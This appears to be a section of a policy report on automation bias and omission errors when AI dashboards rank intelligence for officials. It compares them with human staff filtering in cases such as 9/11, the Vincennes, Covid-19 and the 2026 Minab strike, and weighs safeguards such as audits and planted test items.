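Other research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Ziadeh and Knoche found a similar split among overloaded users. Some accepted the machine's answer to save effort, while others stopped using the machine because it had become one more thing to deal with. Nobody yet knows why people respond differently. Pressure can also produce algorithm aversion, as it seems to have done aboard the *Vincennes*.

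A ranked list probably removes much of this uncertainty. An official who receives a single piece of advice can ignore it and trust her own judgement, which takes no longer than agreeing. Ignoring a ranking takes much longer, because she would have to read the items in some other order or go through them all. When time is short, she will start at the top and stop when she runs out of time, so she may see only what the software put first even if she deeply distrusts it.

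### From visible advice to a ranked briefing

Suppose the minister's dashboard recommends evacuating three villages. The experiments give some reason to hope she would treat the recommendation with caution, because she can see it, a mistake would obviously be serious, and she can ask for the evidence. The Israeli personnel were more cautious with a machine than with human analysts in roughly this situation, although they were deciding whether to use force, not whether to move people to safety.

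If the dashboard instead ranks the engineer's report fifty-seventh, the official has no recommendation to be cautious about. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander before she weighs any alternatives. He describes a targeting screen on which the software highlights one building while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. An experienced commander might well reject that building, but she can't know from experience what the software passed over.

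None of the experiments with soldiers and cadets tested for omission errors. Kahn and colleagues say they could not assess them because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. The Australian trainees always had the stranger in view, and the Israeli experiments concerned strikes that a person or a machine had already proposed.

Parasuraman and Manzey's broader 2010 review is more relevant to missed items. They concluded that automation bias, including omission errors, affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The West Point result doesn't refute this, because it concerns people who followed wrong advice they could see and check.

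The tasks were also too short to test the critics' main fear, that people stop checking a tool after it has been right for months. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and their adviser was wrong half the time. An official who has used a reliable dashboard for months has much better reason to trust it and much more time to get out of the habit of checking it.

Two findings should carry over better. Officials are likely to rely more on software they have been told is well tested, as the cadets did and the senior officers said they would. An inflated claim about a dashboard's accuracy is therefore dangerous in itself, particularly if the tests measured precision and not recall. Expertise in the subject should also help, but only if the expert sees the original report. A water engineer on the minister's staff could spot the message about seepage at the dam if he reads the low-ranked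 items, but not if he receives only the same top twenty as the minister.

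## Whether human staff filter information any better

A water engineer on the minister's staff can flag a message about a dam only if somebody shows it to him. Without a dashboard, the duty officers and the private secretary decide whether he sees it. Critics of machine prioritisation think such staff notice dangers that software ranks low, while supporters think they miss at least as much as the software does.

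Direct comparisons between human staff and AI are rare. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are old and measure object recognition, which is a different skill from choosing what a general should read. Most evidence on how staff filter information comes from research on organisations and official inquiries into disasters.

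### How staff lose information

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described one way that staff filter out uncertainty, which they called "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. For example, an analyst who has two weak reports of a troop movement and one that contradicts them might write that the enemy is "probably" moving. Her section chief, who has read only her note, drops the "probably" to save space. The general then reads that the enemy is moving and can't tell that this rests on two weak reports.

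March and Simon pointed out that whoever receives such a conclusion can do little to check it and mostly has to trust the sender. This gives a lot of influence to whoever first draws the conclusion from the evidence, and that person may be quite junior. Organisations still need people to summarise evidence, because a general who received all of it would be overloaded again. Software also replaces evidence with a conclusion when it reduces a report to a score of 12 out of 100.

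Staff also hold back bad news. In 1962 William Read compared the problems that managers at three American companies thought they had with what their bosses knew about those problems. The managers who most wanted promotion tended to keep their bosses less well informed, especially if they didn't trust them. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found in 1970 that people were less willing to pass on bad news than good news, even when they were telling a stranger and had done nothing to cause it. Software has no career ambitions, but it works from staff reports that may already leave out bad news.

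### What the 9/11 Commission found

The American commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found both a warning that was lost and a conclusion that was passed on without its evidence. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to Osama bin Laden. Bush told the commission he had found that number heartening.

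The commission checked the FBI's total and called it a generous calculation. The FBI had counted each person connected to an investigation separately, and had included one investigation related to a dead person, four concerning people in long-term custody and eight that had been closed. Somebody at the FBI presumably knew how the count worked, but the President received only the total, which reassured him.

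In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. He suggested that the FBI list the schools and contact them. Managers at headquarters were among the addressees, but none of them saw the memo until after the September 11 attacks.

In August 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis arranged the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flying student they suspected of planning a hijacking. When headquarters told other agencies about the case, it left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui meant to seize a plane. The official in charge of international terrorism operations heard about Moussaoui twice, in passing in a hallway, both times as a warning that Minneapolis might call to complain about how headquarters was handling the case.

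Inquiries follow disasters, so we can't use them to estimate how often staff get things right. If a duty officer warns the minister about a dam and the villagers leave in time, nobody appoints a commission to study it. Inquiries are much more useful for tracing where a particular piece of information went.

Whether a dashboard would have helped depends on where the information was lost. A dashboard can't show something that nobody collected. If staff had the information but ranked it too low, better ranking might have helped. If the responsible officer read it and didn't believe it, moving it up the list would probably have changed nothing.

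### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Navy found that the ship's AEGIS combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one believed he had detected a military code.

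Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, since the system was right and the crew rejected its output. They say AEGIS identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the recordings show only that it supplied the correct altitude and code. The crew had to work out from these what kind of aircraft it was. Anyone who misread the altitude, or never looked it up, wasn't rejecting the machine's advice.

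Navy researchers who later studied the problem put more weight on how hard the data were to use. Liebhaber and Feher write in *Air Threat Assessment* that displays of that period were inadequate for combining and conveying such information. They describe a typical ship's combat centre with more than 20 consoles and up to eight display formats, where some critical data were written by hand on a whiteboard or notepad.

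Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why no single reading would have settled the question. A decision-maker with full data would use about twelve variables to judge one aircraft, or about sixty values for five aircraft, some changing by the minute. Many of these values are ambiguous. For example, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat, and one below 10,000 feet is more worrying. The airliner was at about 12,000 feet when the *Vincennes* fired. The crew would have learned more from knowing that it was climbing than from its height, but the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

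The ship's computers had also changed the aircraft's track number during the encounter. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma argued in a 2001 study that crew members who typed the old number could have called up data on a distant plane that really was descending.

There was disbelief as well. One officer said the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged him. Fogarty concluded in his report that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of data to fit the attack they expected may have played a major role. Later experiments make this plausible. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that experienced air defence personnel abandoned their first idea of what an aircraft was when data conflicted with it. The personnel fitted the data into that idea, and in about 36% of cases offered an explanation for the mismatch.

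Somebody had collected the crucial information, but the crew failed to find some of it and explained away the rest. A better display could have prevented the confusion over the altitude, and perhaps over the track number. It would have been less help to a crew who, in the middle of a gun battle, had already decided that they were under attack. Being more cautious in general isn't a safe remedy either. Hutchins and colleagues also describe the USS *Stark*, whose commander held fire because he didn't think an inbound aircraft was a threat. The aircraft attacked and killed members of his crew.

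### Israel, October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas broke through the Gaza border fence and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. In December 2024, a Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin described how Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence branch, had reorganised itself around AI and engineering. Two former senior officers told her they thought this was a major reason the attack came as a surprise. They believed the unit had overvalued its technology's output and made it harder for analysts to take warnings to senior commanders.

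The army's own inquiries, published in summary in February 2025, instead emphasised that the army had misjudged Hamas for years, believing it to be deterred and uninterested in a full-scale war. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack but dismissed it as unrealistic. The night before the attack, officers noticed several unusual signs, including dozens of Israeli SIM cards becoming active in Gaza. Senior commanders discussed these signs in the early hours and decided an attack wasn't imminent. A second panel, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, reviewed the inquiries in November 2025 and said the army had failed to give a warning despite having exceptionally good intelligence.

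The New York Times reported in 2023 that an analyst in Unit 8200 had warned three months before the 7 October attack that a Hamas exercise closely matched the attack plan, and that a colonel had called the scenario imaginary. The newspaper also reported that the unit had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort.

If the report about the radios is right, some information was never collected. But intelligence about the attack plan, the exercise and the SIM cards reached people who could have acted on it, and they didn't believe it meant an attack. A dashboard might have put the plan and the exercise side by side, but according to the newspaper, the analyst had already done that for the colonel, who considered it and disagreed with her.

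Dwoskin's sources could still be right. An organisation could hold a mistaken belief for years and also make it harder for junior analysts to challenge it, and new technology might have added to that difficulty. The army was also investigating itself, so it may have found it easier to blame a shared belief than a reorganisation that some of its leaders had championed. But its published findings don't establish that software displaced the people who gave warnings, and people both gave and rejected the warnings we know most about.

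Software trained on that army's past judgements would probably have learned the belief too, and ranked the attack plan low.

### British government dashboards during Covid-19

From March 2020, Cabinet Office officials compiled a daily dashboard of figures on cases, hospitals and deaths for Boris Johnson's morning meetings on the pandemic. People chose the figures, so the dashboard was a form of filtering by staff. Some of the hospital data passed through a new NHS data store built with several technology companies, including Palantir.

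The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard repeatedly that these figures covered hospitals far better than care homes. Most care homes are private businesses that deal with local councils, and central government began the pandemic with little reliable information about them. Tests were also scarce, so until mid-April health officials usually tested only the first few residents who fell ill in each home. The number of infections in care homes was therefore missing from the dashboard mainly because nobody knew it.

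Care homes in England did have to report deaths to their regulator. But until 29 April, the government's main daily total left out people who had died outside hospital. The government then changed its method and added 3,811 deaths from the preceding weeks. On 28 April, official statisticians had published the regulator's figures, which showed 4,343 Covid-19 deaths in English care homes in two weeks. The homes had already reported each of these deaths, so a different dashboard could have shown them earlier.

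Meanwhile, hospitals had discharged about 25,000 people into care homes between 17 March and 15 April, according to the National Audit Office, and did not test most of them first. The dashboard showed ministers hospital beds but not care homes. This gap is unlikely to have caused the discharge policy, which dates from the dashboard's first days, after ministers had seen hospitals in northern Italy run out of room. Once the policy was in place, though, ministers could see how many beds it freed each day but not how it affected the homes.

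Some information was available but didn't persuade people. Reports that people without symptoms could spread the virus had been circulating since late January. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that he had been advised the evidence was weak and that he regretted not pushing harder. Whether the virus could spread this way directly affected care homes, because testing only residents who were ill would miss infections among everyone else.

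The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended that governments set up systems to collect and share reliable data before the next pandemic and test them in exercises. Its second, in November 2025, concluded that the UK's four governments had done "too little, too late" in early 2020. Software that ranked the available figures perfectly would have solved neither problem. It might have made missing data harder to notice, because a list of the twenty most important numbers looks complete even if it leaves out care homes.

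### The strike on the school in Minab

An American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 182, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

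Every explanation of how the school became a target depends on leaks, because very little about the strike is official. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says that NPR has confirmed a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was responsible, although President Donald Trump had at one point blamed Iran. By July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October the report was still unpublished, and sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon leaders meant to hold it until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

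Officials have been more open about the use of AI in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports officials as saying that the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, as saying that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise". He also said that people made the final decisions.

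Accounts conflict over what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

The leaked accounts agree most closely about the intelligence. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still listed it as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, that tool had no link to the official database planners use to develop targets. The database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and should have been replaced years ago. The analyst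 had recorded the important fact, but for almost seven years it stayed where no targeting officer would look. The case resembles that of the engineer's spreadsheet at the minister's water authority, but the consequences were far worse.

Human reviewers then looked at the target, apparently several times. They included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. This is another case of uncertainty absorption, because each reviewer received a classification and had no particular reason to ask how old its evidence was. Satellite pictures showed a playground, walls and separate entrances, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*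 explains that reviewers who didn't compare recent pictures with older ones would have had little reason for doubt.

Planners reportedly had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. If a proper comparison of old and new pictures took an hour per target, 25 analysts could have finished 1,000 targets in five eight-hour days. That is a small team for a headquarters planning a war, but the analysts may not have been available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, though he also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

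CNN's three sources made the more serious allegation that, before the strike, senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify out-of-date intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people at the last stage saw a sign that something was wrong. Displaying the warnings more prominently on screen might not have helped, because those people had chosen to go ahead without the check.

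Whether AI contributed is still disputed. Semafor's sources blamed people, and Lawfare argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets, with or without AI. But Semafor published in March, before investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. According to Bloomberg, those investigators concluded that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders can't see how much weight the investigators gave each factor or what they meant by over-reliance.

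Some military personnel reportedly expected Maven to catch inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Both could be true. If officers wrongly believed the software was checking for old intelligence, they would have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance and had less reason to check for themselves. This doesn't fit easily with CNN's account of people skipping warnings, although the two may concern different people or parts of the system.

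From what is known so far, better ranking would not have saved the school, because the 2019 note was never among the items Maven could rank. Connecting the two databases might have saved the school, as might a person with a recent photograph and an hour to check it.

People failed to act on warnings elsewhere in the same war, apparently without software being involved. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American reservists at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an unpublished Army report which found that nobody had detected the drone and that the Army had made every effort to prevent deaths. Soldiers from the post told CBS they had seen intelligence before the war that put the site on an Iranian target list. One survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has complained to Congress that leaders ignored warnings about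 the post's thin defences. If he is right, better drone detection would have addressed only part of the problem.

### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the information or the time to challenge the system's recommendation. The witnesses gave opinions on military AI in general, so the hearing adds no findings about Minab.

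Mysyshyn's description also applies to human staff work. The officers who reportedly approved the school as a target had a classification and very little time, and they had not seen the analyst's note. They would have been in much the same position if a clerk had compiled the list by hand. The difference is that software increases the number of decisions. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. A headquarters with a hundred targets a year has time to have somebody check each one again.

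Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked whether anyone could audit an AI system's decisions afterwards, since it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. People's decisions aren't always easier to audit. Software can keep a record, whereas the 9/11 Commission had to rely on memories of hallway conversations.

Staff are still needed to read the record. A Pentagon inspector general's review in May found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the armed forces now have limited ability to find out whether AI is contributing to mistaken attacks on civilians.

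## Which safeguards keep important items from being lost

The usual safeguard against software errors is to have a person approve the output, but a reviewer can't correct the ranking of a report she never received. To keep important reports from being missed, an office has to make rejected items easier to find or assign someone to look for them.

### Dimming items instead of removing them

Dimming low-ranked items works well on a map, as it did for the Navy users, but is less practical in a long list. If the minister's dashboard flags 16 of 1,000 items and greys out the other 984, she would need 49 minutes to read just the grey titles at three seconds each. She has 40 minutes for all her papers, so only an aide could use the grey items.

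Grouping related reports might help. The line "Old earth dam: three reports in three days" is probably easier to notice than three grey titles scattered through a list, provided the software has matched the reports correctly. The map experiments did not test this.

Dimming addresses omission errors by making unflagged items easier to find. Suppose a tool flags 84 of 100 important items and its users find 10% of the other 16. If a better display raised that to 30%, they would find about three more.

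### Showing which sources are missing

Ranking cannot recover information that never reached the software, but a dashboard can list the gaps, for example "Dam inspections: not connected" or "Road reports: last received Tuesday". Such a list takes a few seconds to read, and in 2020 it could have shown British ministers that their figures barely covered care homes.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, describe the danger as repeatedly searching for a needle in the same haystack while ignoring the rest of the field. A list of missing sources shows an official what has not been searched. A person has to compile that list, because software can detect when a connected source has failed but not when a regional office has a useful, unconnected spreadsheet.

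A minister will soon stop reading a notice that never changes, such as "Data may be incomplete", because it gives her no reason to do anything different that day. Too many notices are also a problem. Kahn and colleagues describe how a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots of Air France Flight 447 to recognise that their aircraft had stalled, before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The minister probably needs to see only the gaps in the data that are relevant to a current decision, while her staff keep the full list.

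### Stating confidence

Hughes and colleagues studied how to tell senior officials about the uncertainty in intelligence that AI helped to produce. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. The researchers interviewed analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented results from a plausible AI system to respond to a fictional threat to an election.

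The officials questioned the AI's results much more than they usually question other intelligence. They wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret, and they trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. Most of the technical discussion was among the few who understood AI. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

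One proposal is for analysts to simplify the technical details about an AI system in stages. They would start with measures such as error rates, precision and recall, reduce these to the system's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine the two into one confidence rating. That rating would inform the standard phrases British analysts already use for probability and confidence. Officials who wanted more detail could ask for it.

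An accuracy rating, or a phrase derived from one, takes a busy official almost no effort to read, but it can hide the share of important items that the software misses. The strict setting in the 1,000-item example misses 4 of the 10 important items, yet it classifies 986 of the 1,000 correctly, so it is 98.6% accurate. Software that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. An official who sees only the rating could be reassured by a tool that misses 40% of the important items.

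Confidence ratings mainly prevent commission errors, because they accompany items that reach the screen. A rating for the whole list, such as "last month this list included about six in ten important items", could also help with omissions. The office would have to keep measuring that figure. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases. An inflated rating could be worse than none, as the West Point cadets' trust in a "tested" adviser suggests.

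The wording of a machine's output can also convey confidence that nobody has measured. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Research described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* found a similar effect on laypeople. When experts showed them a model's picture of the future directly, it looked so certain that they no longer saw a need for expert guidance.

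### Explaining the ranking

Software that explains why it ranked an item first may not stop people from relying on it too much. According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In later maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer quick to check.

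A link to the original report lets a minister check whether a border incident should come first. A fluent explanation of the ranking gives her more to read and may persuade her without helping her check it. Checking twelve items takes two minutes at ten seconds each, but two hours at ten minutes each. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking by hand could use up all the time the software saved, and one official told them that language models must cite their sources accurately if analysts are to verify their output.

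Results vary a great deal between systems. Ziadeh and Knoche found that similar explanations made people more confident in one system and more doubtful in another. They also found mixed results for model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and known biases. Some studies reported that the cards reduced automation bias, while others reported no effect.

Explanations usually accompany the items on the list, so they do little about omissions. A short reason beside each low score could help. If the private secretary saw "no deaths, no ambassador, no press coverage" beside the engineer's message, he would realise that none of these reasons bears on whether a dam is safe. But he would see them only if he were already looking at the low-ranked items.

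### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This protects them from anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information they receive. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an early AI report that predicts an imminent attack and continues to influence officials after human analysts have suggested a lower risk.

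Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in 2021, with 199 people who used an AI's advice to make meals healthier. Methods that forced people to think reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A minister who finds such a step irritating can have it removed.

The experiment concerned wrong advice, and its method is difficult to apply to a ranking because nobody can rank six hundred items each morning to compare with the software's list. A private secretary could instead spend five minutes writing down what worries him before he opens the dashboard. Suppose heavy rain is forecast and he writes "dams". If the dashboard shows nothing about them, he will notice and can telephone the water authority. This helps him notice some omissions, but not dangers that hadn't occurred to him.

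### Training people and telling them about changes

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, so that they understand what a system can and can't do before relying on it. To show why the kind of training matters, they compare two American air defence systems that work in similar ways, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS.

Training can change how much people trust a machine without making their decisions correct. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and critics said its training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. The Navy taught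 its crews to expect faulty equipment and had several sailors help identify each aircraft, but the *Vincennes* still shot down an airliner.

Experiencing failures may teach people more than hearing about them. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. They were checking advice they could see, so the study didn't test whether such training would make people search for missing items. An office could try this kind of training by showing new staff a real morning's list and then an important report it left out.

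Training also goes out of date when the software changes. Boeing added a system, MCAS, to its 737 Max airliner and explained it poorly to pilots. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people, and American investigators found that pilots hadn't responded as Boeing had assumed they would. Kahn and colleagues therefore recommend consistent design and clear warnings about any departure from it. A private secretary may have learned over a year that his dashboard ranks engineering reports too low. If the supplier changes the scoring, he needs to know, because he may now be searching in the wrong place.

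### A human channel for warnings

An office can also let people send warnings that the software does not rank. For example, an engineer might have the phone number of a duty officer who must call back, or the right to send one report a month to the minister's private office regardless of its score. Without a limit, people would mark too many reports urgent. If 60 officials each sent one report a month, the private office would receive about two a day, which it could easily read.

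Letting an engineer report concerns to the office addresses omission errors more directly than most changes to the screen. He can also warn of a danger that nobody has measured by explaining in words why he is worried. But this works only if he realises that his report matters and trusts the office not to punish him for a false alarm.

Since 1971, the US State Department has had a formal Dissent Channel that lets diplomats write to the secretary of state's policy staff without going through their superiors. In July 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, 23 members of the American embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after US troops left. Senior officials received the cable, but the channel couldn't make anyone act on it in time, and Kabul fell a month later. Its rules also normally allow 30 to 60 working days for a full reply, which is too slow for an emergency.

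Hughes and colleagues trace the British emphasis on challenge to the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key assessments before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. The review called for a culture that encourages people to question such judgements.

### Auditing what the software rejected

None of these safeguards tells an office how much its dashboard misses. For that, somebody has to read items the software rejected.

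On the strict setting, the software rejects 984 items a day, 4 of which matter. Reading all 984 would defeat the purpose of the software, so the office has an aide read 300 chosen at random from a month's rejected items.

Each item drawn has a 980 in 984 chance of being unimportant. The chance that all 300 are unimportant is therefore:

(980 / 984)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29

So there is about a 29% chance that the aide finds nothing, even though the software misses 40% of the important items. (If he drew all 300 from a single day, the chance would be about 23%, because he would be reading almost a third of that day's rejected items.)

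Suppose a check of 300 rejected items finds none that mattered. If 1% of rejected items mattered, a sample that size would contain none only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 1%. But 1% of the 984 items rejected each day is still nearly 10 missed items. With 6 important items flagged, recall could be as low as 38%.

The table shows what happens with smaller and larger samples, assuming the aide takes one minute per item.

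| Rejected items read | Time needed | Chance of finding none, if 4 in 984 matter | If none found, missed items a day are probably below | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 h 40 min | 67% | 29 | 17% |
| 300 | 5 h | 29% | 10 | 38% |
| 750 | 12 h 30 min | 5% | 4 | 60% |

An office that reads 100 rejected items, finds nothing and announces that its dashboard is safe has therefore learned very little.

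The aide can find missed items faster by starting with those that scored just below the cut-off. Under the lenient setting, 3 of the 4 missed items were among the 42 ranked just below the strict list, and he could read all 42 in 42 minutes. But this check relies on the software's own scores. The fourth missed item is somewhere among the remaining 942 and is probably the most unusual of the four. If he read 300 items drawn at random from that group over a month, he would still have about a 73% chance of missing it. The office needs both checks, because reading near the cut-off finds items the software scored slightly too low, but finding those it scored far too low requires random sampling.

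The aide must also recognise an important item when reading it. If the aide would notice only half of them, the chance of finding none in 300 rises from 29% to 54%. Two readers who don't know the scores would be better than one who does, though they would double the cost.

The office can also work backwards. At the end of each quarter, it lists the events that turned out to matter and checks how the software ranked the first report of each. This takes much less reading and relies less on anyone's guess about importance, but it will miss every warning about a disaster that could have happened but didn't.

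Audits measure how well the software works but rarely rescue a particular report. An aide who reads 10 random rejected items a day has about a 1% chance of picking the engineer's message on a given morning. Audits help later, if the office uses the results to change the threshold, connect a source or stop trusting the list. They are easy to cancel because, although the minister needs to spend only a few minutes a month on the figures, somebody must do several hours of dull reading that usually finds nothing.

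### Planting test items

A cheaper check is to plant invented items whose importance the office already knows. Airports test screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

A minister's office could write 20 realistic warnings, feed them in over a month and count how many the software flags. Collecting 20 genuine ones in the 1,000-item case would mean reading everything that arrived over two days, which would take about 33 hours. With only 20 warnings, the estimate would still be rough. If the software flagged 12, its recall for reports like these would probably be between 36% and 81%.

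Planted items can test staff as well as the software. If the software ranks one low, the office can see whether anyone finds it anyway, which is otherwise very hard to measure. Planted items may also keep staff alert, since people who know there is something to find have more reason to look.

Planted items test only for dangers somebody has imagined. An official who thinks of a dam failure will write a test about dams, and the developers may then adjust the software until it passes. The office still wouldn't know whether the software would catch a danger that neither of them had considered, so planted items can't replace random audits.

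The office must also keep a secret register of the invented test items and remove each one before anybody acts on it. A false report of a failing dam could cause three villages to be evacuated, and after a few such mistakes staff would wonder whether a real warning was another test.

### What institutions recommend and require

Several institutions have published advice or rules, but most of it concerns how people treat the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues (2024), in non-binding advice from a university research centre, recommend user standards, consistent design and regular reviews to keep an organisation's policies in line with what the technology can do. Such reviews are useful for a ministry whose procedure is to pass on the top twenty items without checking the rest.

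The Turing Institute's report is also advisory. It recommends standard wording about AI's limitations, training for analysts and officials, and optional expert briefings just before important decisions. It also proposes a formal accreditation programme, because in 2024 the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for such systems. The intelligence bodies that commissioned the report welcomed it, but it is unclear how many of its recommendations they have adopted.

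American intelligence agencies do have binding rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them, issued the directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless the agency withholds this for operational or security reasons or to protect sources. Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI's findings, and each agency must audit its systems periodically. The audit clause covers performance in general and doesn't mention missed items.

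The directive still seems to be in force, since ODNI listed it among its policies in July 2026. But its rules on managing risk draw on a 2024 presidential memorandum, which President Trump rescinded and replaced in June 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The labelling and audit requirements are in the directive's own text, so they should be less affected. Federal law separately requires intelligence agencies to have AI policies that cover testing and audit documentation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*.

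The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already labels some of its products. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* describes a template for "machine-generated" intelligence, meaning products produced without any human involvement. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told Breaking Defense that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know when no human had been involved so they could assess the risk and ask further questions.

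Such labels are becoming more important. The CIA has produced its first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* explains that analysts there are still working out how to check and cite AI output.

Hughes and colleagues warn that labelling minor uses of AI in detail could overload officials or lead them to give the tool more weight than other sources. They suggest that most finished reports need to state only that analysts used AI, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the tool's limits.

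A label helps prevent commission errors by giving the reader a reason to question what she reads, but it does much less to prevent omissions. If software picks twenty reports that people wrote and rejects the other 980, each of the twenty could truthfully carry no label. ODNI's phrase "substantially influenced" might cover the selection as a whole, but the directive doesn't specifically require an agency to tell the reader how many reports the software left out, or how often it leaves out one that matters.
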